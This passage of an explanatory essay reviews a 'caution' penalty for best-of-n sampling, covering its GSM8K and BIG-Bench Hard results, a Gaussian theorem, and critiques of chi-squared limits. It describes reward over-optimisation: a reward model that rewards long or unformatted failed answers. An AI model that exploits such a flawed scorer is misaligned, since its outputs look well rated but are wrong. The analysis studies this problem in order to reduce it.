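| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution raised the peak by 3.3 percentage points and left accuracy 9.6 points higher at 512 samples. Accuracy fell 1.5 points from its peak in the paper's figures, although the paper describes it as improving steadily with more samples. On the other two sets, caution reduced the decline but did not stop it.

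The penalty needs a large weight. In the experiments, λ is a mixing weight, with 0 meaning the reward model alone and 1 the penalty alone. At 512 samples, GSM8K accuracy was 72.5% at λ = 0.2, 76.0% at 0.4 and 81.0% at 0.8, where the penalty counts four times as much as the score. (The appendix gives the main setting as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, but only 0.8 fits the results.)

The choice of features also mattered. When the predictor was trained to match the features of a randomly initialised network instead of those of the reward model, the best accuracy at 512 samples was 74.9%. Predictors with the reward model's architecture had about half the prediction error of simpler ones but gave slightly lower accuracy, probably because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well.

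### What the penalty alone reveals

On BIG-Bench Hard, selection was most accurate when it used the penalty alone and ignored the reward model's score, reaching 22.1% at 512 samples. Including the score halved that. The predictor was trained without labels or questions from these tasks, so it had little basis for identifying correct answers. Choosing the most familiar answer was still better than choosing at random, which is equivalent to drawing a single sample. All three methods have the same accuracy with one sample, so that accuracy cannot exceed the reward model's peak of 17.3%.

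By contrast, the grader marked almost all of the reward model's top-scoring answers wrong. At least 22% of the questions had a correct answer available, since selection with the penalty picked one out, but selection by the reward model did so for only 1.7%. This is much worse than random noise in the scores could explain, because noise would at worst reduce the choice to chance. The reward model consistently gave higher scores to some feature of failed answers.

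That feature may reflect presentation more than reasoning. Many BIG-Bench Hard tasks offer only a few possible answers, so guessing would score well above 1.7%. The prompt asks for the final answer after a special marker, and Yu, Wu and Block note that some answers to easy questions are right but not in the required format. They also found that the reward model gives higher scores to long explanations. Many of the selected answers may therefore have lacked a final answer that the grader could read, or have reached the limit of 1,024 tokens before giving one. A predictor trained on typical answers would penalise a missing marker whether or not the reasoning was sound.

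The GSM8K examples show both kinds of fault. One problem is to find the amount due after three months on a $100 debt with 2% monthly interest. A highly rated answer treats the rate as annual, makes an arithmetic error, reaches $105 and omits the marker. Another answer gives the correct $106 in the required format, but the reward model scored it lower. Caution gives answers like the second more weight than the reward model alone does. The paper doesn't report how much of the overall gain comes from format, so it is hard to tell how much caution improves the choice of reasoning.

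### Is a limit on the distribution too conservative?

Yu, Wu and Block argue that a chi-squared limit is too conservative because it penalises every departure from the base model, even when the scorer is right about the texts. The losses with the strong scorer support this argument. They argue that their own method can penalise only suspicious texts, but it has no guarantee comparable to that of Huang and colleagues, which holds for any pattern of errors with a given average size.

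The theorem they offer for caution concerns a much simpler world. Each text is a point drawn from a Gaussian distribution in a space with many dimensions, and true quality is a linear function of a few of them. The scorer is exactly right about those few but also responds to others that have nothing to do with quality. Best-of-n then falls short of the best available text by the fraction

1 − 1/√(1 + s²/v²)

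where v is the standard deviation of true quality and s that of the irrelevant part of the score. If the two are equal, the loss is 29%, however many samples the program draws. With caution, the fraction shrinks towards zero as the number of samples grows.

Best-of-n never over-optimises in the theorem's setting. It loses a fixed share of the best available quality, but that quality keeps growing with the number of samples, so its results keep improving too. The theorem therefore shows that caution can beat best-of-n, but does not explain how caution would prevent the decline seen in the experiments.

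Two of the theorem's other assumptions also differ from the method as tested. The theorem assumes that the predictor learns from texts with no irrelevant component, but in the experiment the predictor's training answers came from the same base model as the candidates. The theorem also assumes that the predictor imitates a random network, and that version worked poorly in practice. Yu, Wu and Block present the theorem as a proof of concept, and the case for caution rests on the experiments, which used one base model and mostly one reward model.

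Sriraman and Block criticise the chi-squared limit from another direction. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the choice made by best-of-n unchanged, but it changes the squared error. Since reward models learn from comparisons, the absolute size of their scores means little, and a guarantee stated in terms of squared error may be measuring the wrong thing. They prove that, when judged by win rate, the chi-squared method can do arbitrarily worse than their own variant of best-of-n. That variant uses a more lenient charge, which applies only to probability in excess of M times what the base model gives. (Block is an author of all three papers, so this is partly a researcher revising an earlier position.)

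The chi-squared limit responds to changes in probability and caution responds to unfamiliar representations, but neither measures whether the scorer is wrong. If a base model often writes lists and its scorer overrates them, the predictor will have been trained on many of them, and caution will hardly penalise them.

### When unusual text is good text

Suppose that one text in 1,000 is worthless and one in 10,000 is brilliant, that the scorer gives both the top score, and that both look equally unfamiliar. A top-scoring text then has a 9% chance of being brilliant, so it is sensible to reject it with a penalty for unfamiliarity. If the two frequencies were swapped, the chance would be 91%, and the same penalty would discard the brilliant texts the search was meant to find. The score and the degree of unfamiliarity are the same in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires labels for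 some of the unusual, high-scoring texts.

Large searches make the problem worse. The point of drawing 512 samples is to find a text better than the base model usually writes, and such a text is likely to be unusual in some way. Penalising unusual text does little harm on school mathematics, because a correct solution can look ordinary. Solutions can be written in many acceptable ways, but a grader that checks only the final number gives no credit for an original explanation.

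Some of the benefit should carry over to fluency. Stray word fragments and broken grammar are rare in a base model's output, so a predictor trained on that output would probably penalise them, as PPLM's KL penalty is meant to do. It is less certain to penalise repetition. Loops are easy for a language model to predict, which is why perplexity does not detect them, and the model's internal representations of them might be easy to predict too.

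Style is harder, because the wanted text may itself be unusual. The base model in the PPLM experiments rarely wrote positive text, so a predictor trained on its ordinary output might penalise texts for being positive, even when the user asked for that. Such a predictor would also penalise Shakespeare's lines, to which a modern language model assigned low probability, and might penalise African American English, which toxicity classifiers already score unfairly.

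One possible remedy is to train the predictor on good examples of the wanted style, so that it penalises only what is unusual within that style. The examples would have to be varied, or the predictor would also penalise the dialects and forms they left out. Yu, Wu and Block expect caution to work for safety and alignment tasks as well, but they tested it only on reasoning. They measured how many final answers were correct, so their experiments could not show whether caution makes prose duller or narrower.
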